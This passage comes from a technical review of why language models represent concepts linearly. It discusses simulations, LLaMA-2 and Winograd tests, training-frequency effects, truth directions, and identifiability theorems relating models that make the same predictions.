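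The table gives average cosines between difference vectors for the same concept. "Across" compares token differences with context differences.

| Concepts | SGD: tokens | SGD: contexts | SGD: across | Adam: tokens | Adam: contexts | Adam: across |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.980 | 0.910 | 0.923 | 0.926 |
| 4 | 0.975 | 0.971 | 0.973 | 0.972 | 0.959 | 0.965 |
| 5 | 0.988 | 0.981 | 0.984 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.975 |
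| 6 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.990 | 0.996 | 0.977 | 0.983 |
| 7 | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.981 | 0.966 | 0.918 | 0.929 |

A cosine of 0.97 is an angle of about 14 degrees, so the differences are nearly parallel, and the token and context directions nearly match. This is good evidence that the conflicting pulls of different contexts don't destroy linearity in this model. The proof of Theorem 4 doesn't cover Adam, so either Adam has a similar bias in this problem or the parallel differences have another cause.

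Two features of the design make causes other than the bias of gradient descent plausible. First, the range from 0.3 to 0.7 keeps dependencies between concepts fairly weak. In a graph with two concepts, changing one of them shifts the log-odds of the other by at most 1.69, compared with 2.77 in the earlier example where female and royal tended to co-occur. The log-odds of different word pairs therefore never differ by much. Second, the vectors have only m dimensions, which leaves little room for products of concepts such as gender times royalty. Jiang and colleagues tried fewer dimensions and found slightly lower cosines. A test with stronger dependencies and more dimensions than concepts would be harder, and would help separate the bias of gradient descent from these two explanations.

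The average cosine also stayed high with fewer kinds of context. Ten concepts allow 1,024 different masks, but with at most 50 of them, chosen at random, the average was 0.974 for tokens and 0.946 for contexts.

### When some combinations have no token

To imitate the gaps in real vocabularies, Jiang and colleagues gave some combinations a probability of zero and used an incomplete set of contexts.

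| Concepts | Tokens | Contexts | Across |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.951 | 0.777 | 0.855 |
| 12 | 0.896 | 0.551 | 0.696 |

With 12 concepts, the token differences are still fairly well aligned, but the context differences have a cosine of 0.551, an angle of about 57 degrees. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models may need more training, because the number of vectors grows exponentially, or that the additional zero probabilities may disturb the alignment.

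Insufficient training would affect context embeddings more than token vectors. Each training step adjusts every token vector, because the softmax involves all tokens, but only the embeddings of contexts in the current batch. Twelve concepts give at most 4,096 tokens but up to 531,441 contexts.

The zero probabilities could also affect contexts more than token pairs. Suppose the vocabulary has "king", "queen" and "roi" but not "reine". A context that specifies royal and female but not the language then allows only "queen", as does a context that also specifies English. In the analysis by Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, contexts that allow the same tokens end up with embeddings in the same direction. The step from male to female would then include a step towards English in royal contexts but not in others. Token pairs avoid this problem because a token always specifies every concept. If this explanation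 is right, longer training would not restore the alignment.

The simulations support the parallel token differences of Theorem 4 better than the match between token and context directions that Theorem 5 adds. The differences remain parallel despite the missing combinations, but the match is much weaker in the setting that most resembles a real vocabulary. This also weakens the support for Corollary 8, which derives orthogonal concepts from matched representations.

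### Matching contexts to tokens in LLaMA-2

Jiang and colleagues also looked for this match in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. They took translated sentence pairs in French/Spanish, French/German, English/French and German/Spanish from a collection of books. For each language pair, they drew 150 samples, discarded contexts shorter than 20 tokens or longer than 150, and averaged the differences between the context embeddings. They computed the absolute cosine between this average and the average token difference for each of Park and colleagues' 27 concepts. The cosine was relatively high for the matching language pair, nearly as high for related language pairs, and low for unrelated concepts.

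Good prediction alone would tend to produce this ranking. By the log-odds identity, the dot product of a context difference and a token difference equals the change in the two tokens' log-odds between the contexts. For French/Spanish, it is positive if the model gives Spanish words higher odds relative to French words after Spanish text than after French text. Shears preserve this dot product, so it can be the same whether or not the model's representations match. Theorem 5 makes the stronger claim that the cosine approaches 1, which a ranking of concepts doesn't test.

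The other test uses the Winograd Schema, a set of sentence pairs that differ in one or two words. One pair is "The delivery truck zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" and the same sentence with "slow" in place of "fast". Jiang and colleagues compared the difference between the vectors of the two contexts with the difference between the vectors of the words that distinguish them.

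| Comparison | Mean cosine | Highest cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Context pair and its own words | 0.042 | 0.161 |
| Context pair and another pair's words | 0.011 | 0.081 |

The matching cosines are higher on average, as the theory predicts, but a cosine of 0.042 is an angle of almost 88 degrees. Random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value. Jiang and colleagues attribute the small effect to the complexity of natural language and of large models. They add that abstract concepts may not lie along a single line, in which case cosines are a poor measure. They still regard the partial alignment as strong validation of the theory.

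That conclusion is too strong. The result has the predicted sign, but it provides no evidence that the directions nearly match. It is also at most weak evidence against linear representations, because a concept can have exact but different directions for tokens and contexts, as gender did in the sheared toy model.

The Winograd pairs are also poorly suited to testing the theory. The word "fast" seldom appears again right after a truck is described as going "so fast", so there is little reason to expect a good model to raise the log-odds of "fast" against "slow" at that point. Contexts that end just before the deciding word would be a fairer test.

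When Jiang and colleagues compared the Winograd contexts with the 27 token concepts, the three highest cosines were about 0.3. "Too wide"/"too narrow" and "so short"/"so tall" both matched small/big, which seems reasonable. But these three results were the best of many comparisons.

Because context pairs are scarce, *The Information Geometry of Softmax* takes final-layer embeddings from 10,000 web texts and selects contexts whose three most likely next tokens all belong to one side of a concept, such as past-tense verbs, and have a total probability of at least 0.7. This yields realistic contexts for steering experiments, but it can't provide independent evidence for a match, because choosing contexts by their predicted tokens already makes the two groups differ along the token directions.

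### How often a fact occurs in the training data

These experiments don't explain why some relations are linear in a trained model and others are not. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for an explanation in the training text. They studied 25 factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital, but excluded one from the main analysis because most of its answers were the same.

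Their measure of linearity comes from earlier work by Hernandez and colleagues. For each relation it fits a map

o ≈ Ws + b,

where s is the vector for the subject ("France") at a middle layer and o is the final hidden vector from which the model predicts the object ("Paris"). The matrix W describes how small changes in s affect o, averaged over eight examples. If W were the identity, o − s would be the same vector b for every pair, and the differences would be parallel. A general W also allows many other patterns, so this is a weaker form of linearity than the one in the theorems. It also connects two different layers, whereas the theorems concern only the final one.

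Merullo and colleagues score each map by its "causality", the share of edits to the subject's vector, made using the map, that change the model's answer as intended. For example, an edit might make the model predict that Miles Davis plays the guitar instead of the trumpet.

They tested three open models with public training data: OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J. For the OLMo models, they searched about 2 trillion tokens and counted how often each subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence. The average count for a relation had a correlation of 0.82 with causality. The counts for subjects alone and objects alone had correlations of 0.66 and 0.59. Average causality exceeded 0.9 once subjects and objects had occurred together about this often:

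| Model | Co-occurrences |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6B) | 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 4,000 |

Relations above the threshold had high causality at all eight points examined in the training of the OLMo models, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. Causality apparently depended on how often the model had seen the facts rather than on the stage of training.

This fits the explanation from gradient descent, in which rarer pairs take proportionally longer to align. But any mechanism that needs repeated exposure would give the same pattern. Merullo and colleagues also link their results to matched log-odds, which they describe as a frequency-based condition. However, that condition concerns the ratios between probabilities, which can match for rare words and fail to match for common ones.

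Whether a model knows a fact is also hard to separate from whether it represents the fact linearly, because causality and accuracy usually rise together. The clearest exception is the relation between a star and its constellation, whose subjects and objects occurred together only about 21 times on average. Given five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B answered 84% of questions about this relation correctly, but causality was only 44%. The model can evidently recall some facts without a single linear map that works for the whole relation.

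Merullo and colleagues then estimated word frequencies from measures of linearity. A regression fitted to OLMo-7B and applied to GPT-J estimated the frequency of 65% of objects to within a factor of ten, compared with 42% for a regression based on the model's answer probabilities and 31% for always guessing the mean. A regression fitted to GPT-J and applied to OLMo-7B had a smaller advantage, with 49% compared with 41% for both alternatives. Individual estimates can be far off. "Princess Diana" occurs 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data, but the estimate was 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

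The study can't show that frequency causes linearity, because that would require retraining a model on text with altered frequencies, which Merullo and colleagues considered too expensive. Later work suggests that frequency is only part of the explanation. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) reports a measure that predicts how well linear maps reproduce seven models' answers for different relations. The association remains after controlling for the frequency of the answer tokens and for how many subjects share each object. The second control matters because answers are easier for a linear map to reproduce when most subjects have the same one. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) relates linearity to invented answers, but acknowledges that it could not observe how often each relation occurred in the training data.

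### A direction for truth

Truthfulness lacks the counterfactual word pairs that the theorems rely on, but linear probes can often separate true statements from false ones. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) that this happens because false statements tend to occur together. After a claim that the moon landing was a hoax, a model can lower its loss by assigning more probability to another falsehood.

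Their evidence from real text is indirect. Annotators had marked 2.1% of event mentions in 2,913 news articles as certainly false, and two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. These labels record whether a text presents an event as having happened, which is different from whether the sentence is true. In "The minister did not resign", the resignation would be marked false even if the sentence is true.

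To isolate the effect, Ravfogel and colleagues built an artificial language in which each text has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute. Usually both attributes are correct, as in "France Paris Italy Rome", but in a small share of texts both are random. A model that detects a wrong first attribute should therefore predict the second with less confidence.

The simplest model has one attention layer followed by a normalisation that divides the vector by its length. Before normalisation, the vector at the first attribute is the sum of a part that depends on the subject and a part that depends on the attribute. The vectors for "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" therefore have the same sum as those for "France Rome" and "Italy Paris". No linear probe on these vectors can score both true statements above both false ones, because the two sums would have to differ.

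Normalisation removes this obstacle. The attention layer adds the attribute that the model has stored for the subject and subtracts the one in the text. If the two agree, they cancel and leave a shorter vector. Suppose the squared length is 2 for a true statement and 6 for a false one, and both vectors have a component of 1 that marks the position in the text. Dividing by the length makes that component 0.71 for the true statement and 0.41 for the false one, so a linear probe can separate them with a threshold of 0.56.

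Ravfogel and colleagues also trained one-layer models with adjustable embeddings and attention on texts about 512 subjects, with correct attributes in 99% of the texts. The models memorised the attributes within 1,000 batches, but the linear truth signal appeared only after about 7,500. As in the simplest model, the signal was present only after normalisation. The models did not develop it when all the training texts were true, which supports the idea that they need examples of falsehoods occurring together. Small transformers trained on simple English statements, one relation at a time, also memorised facts first and learned to separate true from false later.

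The results for larger models support parts of this account. In LLaMA3-8B, placing two false statements before a question instead of two true ones reduced the probability of the correct answer by a factor of about 4.6. The model could do this by imitating recent errors, without a linear truth direction. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore added three times the difference between the average vectors for true and false statements at layer 11. The probability of the correct answer tended to rise, even after false statements. This suggests that the direction affects the answer, but does not show how training produced it.

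They also followed Pythia-6.9B through its training. The table gives the share of facts the model completed correctly and a score for how well a linear probe distinguished true from false contexts (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

| Training step | Facts completed | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.467 |
| 5,000 | 0.435 | 0.648 |
| 20,000 | 0.655 | 0.754 |
| 80,000 | 0.822 | 0.799 |
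| 143,000 | 0.875 | 0.831 |

The two measures rise together for much of training, without the clear delay seen in the small models. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest this is because Pythia keeps encountering new facts. They found no evidence that normalisation creates the truth direction in Pythia. Instead, the signal builds up gradually over many layers. The experiments with the artificial language show that falsehoods occurring together can be enough to produce a linear direction, but the mechanism in larger models is probably different. The study does not test matched log-odds or the max-margin argument, because neither explains how a model compares a subject with its attribute.

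### Linear structure before the final layer

Truth is also one of several concepts that are clearest in earlier layers, and the log-odds identity does not directly cover those layers. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found that Gemma-2-2B represented truthfulness most strongly in the middle of the network, while toxicity and sentiment settled in later layers.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) may explain the linear structure of facts in such layers. Its theory predicts that a subject's vector contains a linear component for the answer to each relation, such as a person's birthplace and occupation. In Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, linear maps from the best layer ranked the correct answer first in 53–55% of cases, compared with 14–18% for always choosing the most common answer. The signal was considerably weaker in the input embeddings, so the networks must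 build much of it in later layers. The experiment tests how models store facts, and its result could hold whether or not gradient descent aligns token differences at the output.

*How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) reports that the main direction accounts for a growing share of the variation in concept vectors as training proceeds. Theorem 4 and the theory of Yang and colleagues both predict growing alignment, the latter for much of training, so growth alone is not enough to distinguish them.

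## Linear properties shared by models that make the same predictions

Most of the experiments described so far examine one model at a time, but researchers report linear concept directions in models that differ in size, architecture and initial weights. Marconato and colleagues ask how much of this agreement follows from the predictions alone, and in particular whether a linear property of one model must also hold in every other model with the same next-token probabilities.

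### What the predictions determine

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the probabilities a model assigns determine it. Suppose a model's predictions depend on two parameters only through their sum. The values 1 and 4 then give the same predictions as 2 and 3, so the sum is identifiable but the two parameters are not. The weights of a neural network are also not identifiable, because swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function they compute. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, therefore study the identifiability of the functions f and g instead of the weights.

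As the first section showed, replacing every g(y) by Ag(y) + b and every f(x) by A⁻ᵀf(x) leaves all probabilities unchanged, so the predictions determine f at most up to an invertible matrix. Roeder and colleagues prove that, roughly, no other change to f and g preserves the predictions if the model satisfies the diversity condition.

The diversity condition requires that the embeddings f(x) span the d-dimensional space, and that the differences g(y) − g(y0), for some fixed token y0, span it too. Let (f, g) be a model that satisfies this condition, and let (f′, g′) be another d-dimensional model that gives the same probabilities. The proof has four steps.

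1. Equal probabilities imply equal log-odds. By the log-odds identity, f(x)·(g(y) − g(y0)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y0)) for every context x and token y.
2. Choose d tokens whose differences from y0 are linearly independent in the first model. Let G be the matrix with these differences as columns, and G′ the matrix of the same tokens' differences in the second model. Step 1 then gives Gᵀf(x) = G′ᵀf′(x). Since G is invertible, f(x) = Bf′(x) with B = (Gᵀ)⁻¹G′ᵀ, and this matrix is the same for every context.
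3. The embeddings f(x) span the space, and each of them is B times some vector. The range of B is therefore the whole space, so B is invertible.
4. Substitute f′(x) = B⁻¹f(x) into step 1. Because the f(x) span the space, the vectors they multiply must be equal, which gives g′(y) − g′(y0) = Bᵀ(g(y) − g(y0)). With A = Bᵀ, this means that f′(x) = A⁻ᵀf(x) and g′(y) = Ag(y) + b for some fixed vector b.

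The toy model and its sheared version illustrate step 2. With "king" as y0, the differences for "queen" and "man" are (0, 2) and (−3, 0) in the original model and (2, 2) and (−3, 0) in the sheared one. These four vectors determine B, which sends (u, v) to (u, u + v). B turns the sheared embeddings (1, −2) and (1, 0) into the original (1, −1) and (1, 1), and it would also turn the sheared embedding of any other context into the original one.

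This version of the proof, from Marconato and colleagues, requires diversity in only one of the two models. Roeder and colleagues assume that G and G′ are both invertible. They also omit the vector b from the relation for g. This makes the stated relation too strong, because adding b to every unembedding changes no prediction but is not a linear map.

The condition on the unembeddings requires at least d + 1 tokens. An image classifier with ten classes can therefore satisfy it only with nine or fewer dimensions, but language models usually have far more tokens than dimensions. Roeder and colleagues add that randomly initialised vectors satisfy the condition with probability one.

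An invertible matrix keeps parallel vectors parallel, so under the diversity condition, if the king/queen and man/woman differences are exactly parallel in one model, they are exactly parallel in every distribution-equivalent model of the same dimension.

### Comparing separately trained models

Roeder and colleagues tested how close trained networks come to this ideal. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds linear combinations of one model's coordinates that correlate as strongly as possible with linear combinations of the other's. An average correlation of 1 means the two representations are linearly related.

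The simplest experiment was designed to satisfy the assumptions. A small network with a two-dimensional representation assigned points in the plane to 18 classes, and two new networks with the same architecture but different random starts learned to reproduce its labels. The average correlation between the new networks reached its maximum after about 4,000 training steps. In a second experiment, networks learned to match the top and bottom patches of small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset. The networks became more similar with longer training, more data, and wider hidden layers (from 64 to 8,192 units).

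The language-model experiment compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, after reducing each representation to between 16 and 768 principal components, the directions in which the representations vary most. Representations in the last layer were much more strongly correlated between models than those in three earlier layers. The theorem covers only the last layer, so one would expect this contrast if the theorem were relevant. But the four models have different numbers of dimensions and make different predictions, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to any pair of them.

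### Models that do not use the whole space

Marconato and colleagues drop both the diversity condition and the requirement of equal dimension. Let F be the span of a model's context embeddings and D the span of its unembedding differences. A component of f(x) perpendicular to D cannot affect any log-odds, and neither can a component of an unembedding difference perpendicular to F. Removing these components leaves two effective subspaces:

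- E, for contexts, is the projection of D onto F.
- N, for tokens, is the projection of F onto D. This is the subspace N from the lemma on proportional log-odds.

The subspaces can point in different directions, but they have the same dimension, which Marconato and colleagues call the model's effective complexity. This dimension equals the rank of a table with a row for each context, a column for each token, and entries ln [p(y|x) / p(y0|x)]. The entries depend only on the model's probabilities, so models that make the same predictions have the same effective complexity, even if their representations have different numbers of dimensions.

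Two models are extended-linearly equivalent if they have the same effective complexity, one invertible linear map relates their subspaces E, another relates their subspaces N, and the two maps together preserve all the dot products. By Theorem 5, two models give the same probabilities exactly when they are extended-linearly equivalent. The proof follows the same steps as before, but with pseudo-inverses, which invert a matrix only on the subspace where that is possible.

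The theorem does not restrict the components outside E and N, so these can differ between models in any way, including non-linearly. In an invented example, the toy model has a third coordinate that is 0 in the unembeddings of all four tokens. The unembedding differences then span only a plane, and the third coordinate of f has no effect on the predictions. The example also includes two contexts, about "His Majesty" and "Her Majesty".

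| Context | f in Model 1 | f in Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "He ruled…" | (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) |
| "She ruled…" | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 3) |
| "His Majesty ruled…" | (2, −1, 0) | (2, −1, 0) |
| "Her Majesty ruled…" | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, −3) |

Both models make identical predictions. In Model 1, the step from the male to the female context is (0, 2, 0) in both pairs. In Model 2, the steps are (0, 2, 3) and (0, 2, −3), which are 113 degrees apart. No linear map can turn Model 1's embeddings into Model 2's, because a linear map would preserve the equation "He" − "She" = "His Majesty" − "Her Majesty", which holds for the embeddings in Model 1 but not in Model 2. The models agree again once we project their embeddings onto E, which is the plane of the first two coordinates in both cases.

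Marconato and colleagues give a similar counterexample in two dimensions. One coordinate of the embeddings doesn't affect the predictions, and adding a cosine wave to it bends straight lines of embeddings into curves.

The theorem covers models with different dimensions, but it is of limited use for comparing small and large models. Two models that use all their dimensions cannot make exactly the same predictions if they differ in size. For example, a model with 4,096 dimensions that satisfies the diversity condition has an effective complexity of 4,096. A model with 2,048 dimensions cannot reach that number, so the two must differ in some of the probabilities they assign.

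### Answers that are linear in the text's embedding

Parallel differences concern fixed lists of words. To cover longer texts, Marconato and colleagues adapt relational linearity, an idea that Paccanaro and Hinton introduced in 2001. Take a text s, such as "All roads lead to Rome", and a question q, such as "What is the written language?" The model computes one embedding, f(s), for the text alone and another, f(s + q), for the text followed by the question. The model represents the question linearly if the part of f(s + q) that matters for the answer is a fixed linear function of f(s), plus a constant.

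Formally, choose a subspace Γ of D that contains the unembedding differences between the relevant answers, and let P be the projection onto Γ. There must be a matrix Q and a vector r, both depending on the question but not on the text, such that

P f(s + q) = P (Q f(s) + r) for every text s.

Merullo and colleagues used a measure of linearity from Hernandez and colleagues. It has a similar form, but it maps a middle layer to the final one. Here both embeddings come from the final layer.

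For a yes/no question, let δ = g("yes") − g("no"). The log-odds identity gives

ln [p(yes|s + q) / p(no|s + q)] = f(s + q)·δ = f(s)·w + c,

with w = Qᵀδ and c = r·δ. The vector w is therefore a linear probe. Applied to the embedding of the text alone, it gives the model's answer to a question that nobody has asked yet.

This definition doesn't need counterfactual pairs, so it extends to concepts such as truthfulness, for which one could append "Is this true?" to the text. The definition concerns the model's answer, which may be wrong. A model whose odds of answering "yes" are the same for every text also satisfies it, with w = 0.

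Steering also has a counterpart. Let q0, q1 and q2 be the questions of whether a sentence is in English, is in Italian, and contains a plus sign, with probes w0, w1 and w2. A vector v that changes only the reading for q0 must have a non-zero dot product with w0 and a zero dot product with w1 and w2. Such a vector exists exactly when w0 is not a linear combination of w1 and w2. For questions like these, Marconato and colleagues' Proposition 19 requires only the weaker condition that w0 not be parallel to w1 or w2. That condition can hold when w0 = w1 + w2, but then any v that leaves the readings for q1 and q2 unchanged also leaves the reading for q0 unchanged.

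In a standard transformer, later positions do not use the final-layer embedding of earlier text. So adding v to f(s) changes what the probe reads and the prediction of the token right after s, but not the model's answer once the question is appended.

### All models or none

Suppose one model represents a question linearly on a subspace Γ inside N, and the vectors used to read the answers from f(s) also lie in E. Then, by Theorem 14, every distribution-equivalent model represents the question linearly too, on the corresponding subspace.

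For a yes/no question, a short argument shows why. If w lies in E, it is the projection onto F of some combination of unembedding differences, say with weights c1, c2 and so on for tokens y1, y2 and so on. The dot product f(s)·w is then the same combination of log-odds, so

ln [p(yes|s + q) / p(no|s + q)] = c + c1 ln [p(y1|s) / p(y0|s)] + c2 ln [p(y2|s) / p(y0|s)] + …

for every text s. In other words, the log-odds of the answer are a fixed weighted sum of the log-odds for the word that would have come next without the question. For "Is the text written in English?", the sum might give a large weight to "the" against "le". The equation contains nothing but probabilities, so if it holds for one model it holds for every model with the same predictions.

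The requirement that w lie in E excludes information in f(s) that doesn't affect the next-token prediction. Suppose the third coordinate in the toy model counted the commas in the text, and the model's log-odds of "yes" to "Does the text contain more than ten commas?" were always that count minus 10.5. The probe w = (0, 0, 1) would predict the answer perfectly. Another model could set the third coordinate to 0 for every text and still make the same predictions, including the same answers about commas, because the network computes f(s + q) from the words themselves, not from f(s). Unless the first two coordinates determined the count linearly, no linear probe on f(s) would work in the second model. Under the diversity condition, E and N are the whole space, so such exceptions cannot arise.

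By Theorem 15, two unembedding differences are parallel within N in one model exactly when they are parallel within the corresponding subspace in any distribution-equivalent model. This follows from the lemma on proportional log-odds.

### Why linearity recurs, and why it exists

These theorems could explain why many models have the same linear properties. If several models have enough capacity to match the true distribution of text and training succeeds, they assign the same probabilities to text and therefore share the properties the theorems cover.

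The theorems do not explain why all models that make the same predictions should have a linear property, rather than none of them. They also apply to the earlier example where female and royal were correlated, in which no accurate model has an exact gender direction. Marconato and colleagues accept this limit. They distinguish the ubiquity of linear properties, which they study, from their origins, which Jiang and colleagues try to derive from assumptions about hidden concepts. The theorems also only compare learned representations with one another. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) raises the separate question of how a learned representation relates to the variables that generated the data.

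Marconato and colleagues also point out that trained models appear more regular than their theorems require. Parallel differences are often visible when researchers plot vectors along their first few principal components, a method called PCA. The theorems guarantee parallelism only inside the effective subspaces, and large distortions outside them would dominate a PCA plot without changing any prediction. In Model 2 above, the third coordinate has a variance of 4.5, compared with 1 for the gender coordinate and 0.25 for the first, so a plot would mostly show the coordinate that has no effect on the predictions. Since real plots show parallel differences, Marconato and colleagues infer that the distortions in those models are small.

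They suggest two explanations. One is that developers happen to choose dimensions for which the diversity condition holds, which rules out distortions. This is plausible when vocabularies are much larger than the number of dimensions. The other is that the architecture or the training algorithm favours some of the equivalent models over others. Weight decay might do this, because it shrinks any component of the unembeddings that does not help prediction.

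Even under the diversity condition, the theorems guarantee only that exactly parallel differences stay parallel across models that make the same predictions, while researchers observe approximate alignment. For example, the unembedding differences (0, 2) and (0.2, 1) have a cosine of 0.98. Multiplying the first coordinate of every unembedding by 100 and dividing the first coordinate of every context embedding by 100 leaves all predictions unchanged. But the differences become (0, 2) and (20, 1), with a cosine of 0.05. Equal predictions therefore don't explain why ordinary cosines are high across models. Cosines under Park and colleagues' inner product Σ⁻¹ don't change under this rescaling.

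### Conditions that real models do not meet

Theorem 5 requires the two models to assign exactly the same probability to every token in every context. Training may not produce such agreement if it gets stuck before reaching the lowest loss, and Marconato and colleagues give two other reasons. The first is that a model with a fixed number of dimensions may not be able to represent the true distribution. With enough dimensions, models of this form can approximate any distribution arbitrarily well, but the existing proof covers real-valued inputs, not text, and an exact match may not be possible with any finite number of dimensions.

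The other reason is that a softmax gives every token a positive probability, but some sequences never occur in real text, so no model of this form can match the distribution of real text exactly. For example, models A and B in the section on matched log-odds had the same loss but divided the tiny probability of impossible words differently.

The two models must also share a vocabulary, so the theorem does not apply to LLaMA-2 and Pythia-1B, for example. Marconato and colleagues expect a similar result to hold for the tokens two models have in common, under suitable conditions, but have not proved it.

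### Nearly equal predictions

Two trained models can make nearly the same predictions, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, without their representations being nearly related by a matrix. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove this in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*. The KL divergence is the extra loss from using one model, p′, to predict text generated by the other, p. It is the average of ln [p(y|x) / p′(y|x)] over contexts x and over tokens y drawn from p.

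Their counterexample permutes the unembeddings. Here is a version with four tokens in the plane, all with unembeddings of length ρ.

| Token | g in Model 1 | g in Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| king | (ρ, 0) | (ρ, 0) |
| queen | (0, ρ) | (−ρ, 0) |
| woman | (−ρ, 0) | (0, ρ) |
| man | (0, −ρ) | (0, −ρ) |

Suppose the text contains four equally common contexts, each always followed by a different one of these tokens. In both models, each context's embedding has length 1 and points in the same direction as the unembedding of the token that follows it. The correct token then has a score of ρ, the token opposite it has −ρ, and the other two have 0. As ρ grows, the probability that both models give the correct token approaches 1, so the differences between their predictions vanish.

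| ρ | KL divergence | Loss of each model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.033 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.000091 |
| 20 | 0.00000004 | 0.000000004 |

The context embeddings do not depend on ρ, and no linear map relates the two models' sets, because the embeddings of the "king" and "woman" contexts add up to zero in Model 1 but to (1, 1) in Model 2. In Model 1, "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" both equal (−ρ, ρ), so gender has an exact direction. In Model 2, these differences are (−2ρ, 0) and (0, 2ρ), which are perpendicular. Both models satisfy the diversity condition and have the same loss, and the KL divergence between them can be made arbitrarily small.

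The two models differ in the relative probabilities they give to improbable words. In the "king" context with ρ = 10, Model 1 makes "queen" about 22,000 times as likely as "woman", and Model 2 reverses this ratio. But neither word has a probability above 0.00005 in either model, so the difference barely affects the KL divergence, which, like the training loss, weights each token by its probability. Parallelism depends on log-odds, including those of words that almost never occur.

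Nielsen and colleagues show that when every training input has exactly one correct label, two models can both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss and still have representations that are far from linearly related. Most long contexts in a language model's training data have only one label. But language models also process many contexts where several words are plausible, and a small KL divergence between two models limits how much their log-odds between those words can differ. If both "king" and "queen" are common after "The throne passed to the", the two models must have similar odds of "king" versus "queen" there. The result therefore rules out a general guarantee that the representations are close to linearly related, but it does not measure how much those of real language models differ.

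To guarantee that two models' representations are close to linearly related, Nielsen and colleagues define another distance between models, based on how log-probabilities vary across inputs and labels. They weight all labels equally when measuring variation across labels, including very improbable ones. If two models with d-dimensional representations are within ε of each other under this distance, their representations differ by at most 2dε on a scale that measures how far they are from being linearly related. The bound becomes weak in large models. With 4,096 dimensions it is 8,192ε, so the distance must be extremely small for the theorem to guarantee much similarity.

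Nielsen and colleagues then trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, where each image has one correct label. Some of the networks performed about equally well but had substantially different representations, apparently through a mechanism like the one in the counterexample. On synthetic data, wider networks learned distributions that were closer to one another under the new distance, and their representations were also more similar. Roeder and colleagues had also found more similar representations in wider networks. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that larger models' inductive biases promote this similarity, which good predictions alone do not guarantee.

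## Recovering hidden concepts up to a linear map

Two models can have linearly related embeddings even if neither embedding corresponds to the concepts behind the text. Liu and colleagues therefore compare the embedding with hidden variables that they assume generated the text. They argue that the embedding f(x) is approximately a linear function of these variables' log-posteriors, the logarithms of their probabilities given the context x.

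### From hidden concepts to the embedding

In their model, each text comes from a list c of discrete concept values. The concepts can depend on one another in any way. The list generates both a context x and a next token y:

p(x, y) = the sum over all lists c of p(c) p(x|c) p(y|c).

The context therefore provides information about the next token only through the concepts. Unlike in the latent conditional model, a context can make one value of a concept more likely without determining the value, and a token can leave some concepts undetermined.

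The derivation assumes that the trained model's probabilities equal the true ones. It takes four steps.

1. By Bayes' rule, p(y|x) = p(c|x) p(y|c) / p(c|x, y) for any list c that is compatible with x and y.
2. Take logarithms. The left side does not depend on c, so we can average the right side over all lists, giving each the weight p(c|y). The result is the average of ln p(c|x), plus a constant b(y) for each token, minus h(x, y), which is the average of ln p(c|x, y).
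3. Subtract the same equation for a fixed token y0. By the log-odds identity, f(x)·(g(y) − g(y0)) equals the sum over c of (p(c|y) − p(c|y0)) ln p(c|x), plus b(y) − b(y0), minus h(x, y) − h(x, y0).
4. Choose d tokens whose unembedding differences from y0 are linearly independent, as the diversity condition allows. Solving their d equations gives f(x) = A q(x) + b − r(x). Here q(x) lists ln p(c|x) for every c, the matrix A and the vector b are the same for every context, and r(x) is the error that comes from h.

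The matrix A is generally not invertible. With 20 binary concepts, it has 1,048,576 columns, one for each list, while the embeddings of the smaller LLaMA-2 model have 4,096 coordinates. The weights p(c|y) − p(c|y0) also sum to zero, so A discards any constant added to all the log-posteriors. So even when the error is zero and the log-posteriors determine the embedding, it may be impossible to recover the log-posteriors from the embedding.

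### Reading out one binary concept

Suppose that gender is the only concept and that r(x) is zero. Let s(x) be the log-odds of female against male given the context. Because the weights for the two genders add up to zero, the formula becomes

f(x) = s(x)a + b

for some fixed vector a. All the embeddings lie on one line, and the position along it gives the log-odds of gender. If a is not zero, a probe w with w·a = 1 recovers them exactly, since w·f(x) − w·b = s(x).

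For example, let a = (2, 1) and b = (0, 3). A context that makes female 90% likely has s = 2.20 and the embedding (4.39, 5.20). The probe w = (0.4, 0.2) gives 2.80 for this embedding and 0.60 for b, and the difference is s, 2.20. Logistic regression fits a probe of this form, so it can recover how likely each gender is as well as which one is more likely.

With several binary concepts, the same argument works if they are independent given every context. The logarithm of p(c|x) is then a sum with one term per concept, and the embedding is

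f(x) = s1(x)a1 + s2(x)a2 + … + b.

Each concept has its own direction, and a probe can isolate the concept if its direction is not a combination of the others. This independence is a strong condition, and it fails in the earlier example where female and royal tended to go together, because the two are still correlated in the context that fixes no concepts.

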